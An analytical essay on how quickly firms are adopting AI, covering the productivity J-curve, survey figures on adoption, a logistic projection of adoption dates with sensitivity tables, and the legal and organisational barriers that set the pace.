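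The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the productivity J-curve to explain why a useful technology may at first seem to achieve nothing. Suppose a firm's 100 employees process 100 orders a day. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning the process around AI, and output falls to 90. Official statistics show a 10% drop in productivity because they don't count the new process as output. A year later, all 100 employees are back on orders and process 120 a day. Productivity now appears to have jumped by a third, although the real gain since the start is 20%. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like the letter J.

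Disappointing results therefore don't prove that AI is failing. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no effect on workers' earnings or hours two years after adoption, and ruled out any effect above 2%. This result is consistent with the bottom of a J-curve, but also with AI making little difference. One way to tell which explanation is right would be to follow the firms that reorganised first. If the J-curve applies, their measured productivity should rise before that of other firms.

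### Whether software should spread faster

The common claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology depends on when the count begins. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay reports that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* gives a similar share, 39% to 45%, for years five and six. The internet reached that share of households in year five, the personal computer in year 22 and electric service in year 26. The two accounts evidently start counting for AI about three years apart. AI clearly spread faster than the internet if counted from the later start, and about as fast if counted from the earlier one. Either way, it spread much faster than the computer, which cost a great deal more to try.

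*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) shows how fast AI can spread when there are almost no barriers. At one elite American college, 80% of students had adopted it within two years of ChatGPT's release. They already owned the devices they needed and could use AI for free. The study also suggests that AI replaced several separate tools with one, and that industries that use many specialised programs might adopt it just as quickly.

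A student, however, can start using AI without asking anyone. An accountant may need approval from the firm, access to clients' files and a partner willing to sign the result. The college is therefore good evidence that people adopt AI quickly when they can decide alone, but weak evidence about how quickly they adopt it when several people have to agree to change the work.

The factories are also an imperfect guide, because their owners often needed a new building before they could rearrange the machines. A firm can change who checks an invoice without changing its building. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the gain from AI came within months of adoption. Office work should therefore adapt in much less than 40 years. But training, trust and the division of responsibility also took time in the factories, and these don't arrive over the internet with the software.

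### How fast firms are adopting AI now

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any part of their business. The share that said yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, about two in five firms said yes.

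An older version of the question asked only about AI used "in producing goods and services". In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from those answers that firms using AI employed 11% of workers, a percentage point less than before, with a sharp fall among the largest firms. Most of the difference between that 11% and the 22% eight months later comes from the wording of the question and from counting firms instead of their workers, so the two figures don't show that use doubled.

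Other surveys give much higher figures. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarised in Japanese. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, as The Tribune reported in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* also covered larger companies.

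| Survey | Firms that use AI | Signs of deeper use or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, July 2026 | 22% | not part of this question |
| NBER, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% (78% in the US) | 89% saw no effect on productivity in three years |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 86%, up from 77% in 2025 | 15% had fully integrated AI into core operations |
| McKinsey, August 2026, revenue above $1 billion | 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% | 37% of all firms surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, the same as a year earlier |

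Figures of 22% and 78% for the same country cannot both describe the typical firm. The Census figure is the best guide to firms in general because the Census Bureau surveys a cross-section of businesses, including many tiny ones. Larger or more productive firms were more likely to use AI in the NBER survey, and people who have attended a Goldman Sachs business course are probably more ambitious than most owners.

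The surveys are more consistent on how shallow the use is. Executives in the NBER survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it. Adoption is patchy even among very large companies. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said in November 2026 that he still sometimes came across Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents, according to thezvi's *AI #193*. In McKinsey's results, many more large firms are expanding their use of agents, but the share of firms that profit from AI has not risen. These firms may be at the bottom of a J-curve, or they may have bought something of little use to them.

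### Where the Census trend leads

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few holdouts remain. On such a curve, the number of users divided by the number of non-users grows by the same factor in each period:

*users / non-users = p / (1 − p), where p is the share of firms that use AI*

The ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't rose from 0.22 (0.18 / 0.82) in November 2025 to 0.28 (0.22 / 0.78) in July 2026. If it kept growing by the same factor of 1.285 every eight months, it would reach 1, with half of all firms using AI, after about five more periods, in late 2029, and 9, with 90% of firms using AI, after nearly 14 periods, in autumn 2035.

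These dates are much less certain than they look because they depend on a rise of only four percentage points. The table shows how the dates would change if one or both readings were off by one point.

| November 2025 | July 2026 | Half of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 22% | late 2029 | 2035 |
| 18% | 23% | early 2029 | 2033 |
| 18% | 21% | early 2031 | 2038 |
| 17% | 23% | 2028 | 2032 |
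| 19% | 21% | 2033 | 2045 |

The curve also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If a fifth of them never do, the share using it reaches half only about four months later, but it never reaches 90%. The curve doesn't allow for reversals either, such as the one Mint reported among large firms. Executives in the NBER survey expected the share of firms using AI to rise from 69% to only 75% within three years.

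On the main curve, 30% of American firms will be using AI by August 2027, when Suleyman's forecast period ends. Use could accelerate, but it would have to do so very suddenly for his forecast to come true.

Even if 90% of firms used AI, the gap between what AI could do and what it is used for would still be wide, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only one purpose. A town might have nine shops that employ two people each and a hospital that employs 982. If every shop writes its advertisements with a chatbot and the hospital uses no AI, 90% of the town's employers use AI, but they employ fewer than 2% of its workers. Even in the shops, AI does only one of dozens of tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey, fewer than one in five of the firms that used AI had fully integrated it.

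### What users and executives expect

People who use AI a lot expect it to improve quickly. Anthropic reports that nearly six in ten Claude users in a survey expected progress within a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work by then. People in jobs with little recorded use of AI expected about as much progress as those in jobs with a lot. Construction managers, for example, expected roughly as much as software engineers. Experience made no real difference either.

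Anthropic compares this to a rising tide that lifts every occupation. But respondents may have been thinking of AI's progress in general rather than the tasks it still fails at in their own jobs. Model limitations have fallen much faster in programming than in most fields, so equal progress everywhere would be surprising. Anthropic linked the answers to respondents' AI use in May and June 2026, so it could check them by asking the same people again in spring 2027.

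Executives expect much less to change. In the NBER survey, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, and 60% of firms predicted no effect. Anthropic asked users what AI will be able to do, while the NBER asked executives what it will do for their firms, so both groups could be right. If they are, the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would widen.

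### Three different speeds

Law, models and organisations change at such different speeds that a single date for all the barriers would mean little.

| Barrier | Usual pace | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Model limitations | months | research, computing power, and how easily developers can test the results |
| Legal constraints | often years, but sometimes days | legislatures, regulators, courts and accidents |
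| Organisational barriers | months in keen software firms, probably years elsewhere | training, trust, budgets and who has to agree |

Of the barriers to using AI, the limits of the models themselves have fallen fastest. The length of the programming tasks that models can complete has doubled every few months since 2024. McCrory estimates that AI output, adjusted for gains in capability, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while firms' use of AI grew by a few percentage points.

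Legal change is slow to start and then abrupt. After the FDA's decision on AI eye exams, American clinics waited almost three years for a billing code, but California barred Waymo's cars from freeways within a week of new incidents. The law can also slow reorganisation inside a firm. Ryan Petersen, who runs the logistics company Flexport, said a large European competitor had told him it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees. This is one executive's anecdote, and a council that objects to one use of AI may well accept another.

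Paid help can speed up reorganisation. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for spraying pesticides. But an engineer can visit only so many customers, so this help spreads much more slowly than a new model.

How long it takes to adopt AI for a particular use also depends on whether people tackle the barriers one after another or at the same time. Suppose a model will be good enough for some task in one year, the law will allow it in three, and a firm needs five years to reorganise. If the firm waits for the law before it starts, it will be ready in eight years. If it starts now, it will be ready in five. Waymo prepared before it had approval in San Diego, and was ready to open there within weeks of getting it. Few firms will risk starting early if they doubt that the law will change, so a legislature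 can speed up adoption by announcing early what it will permit and when.
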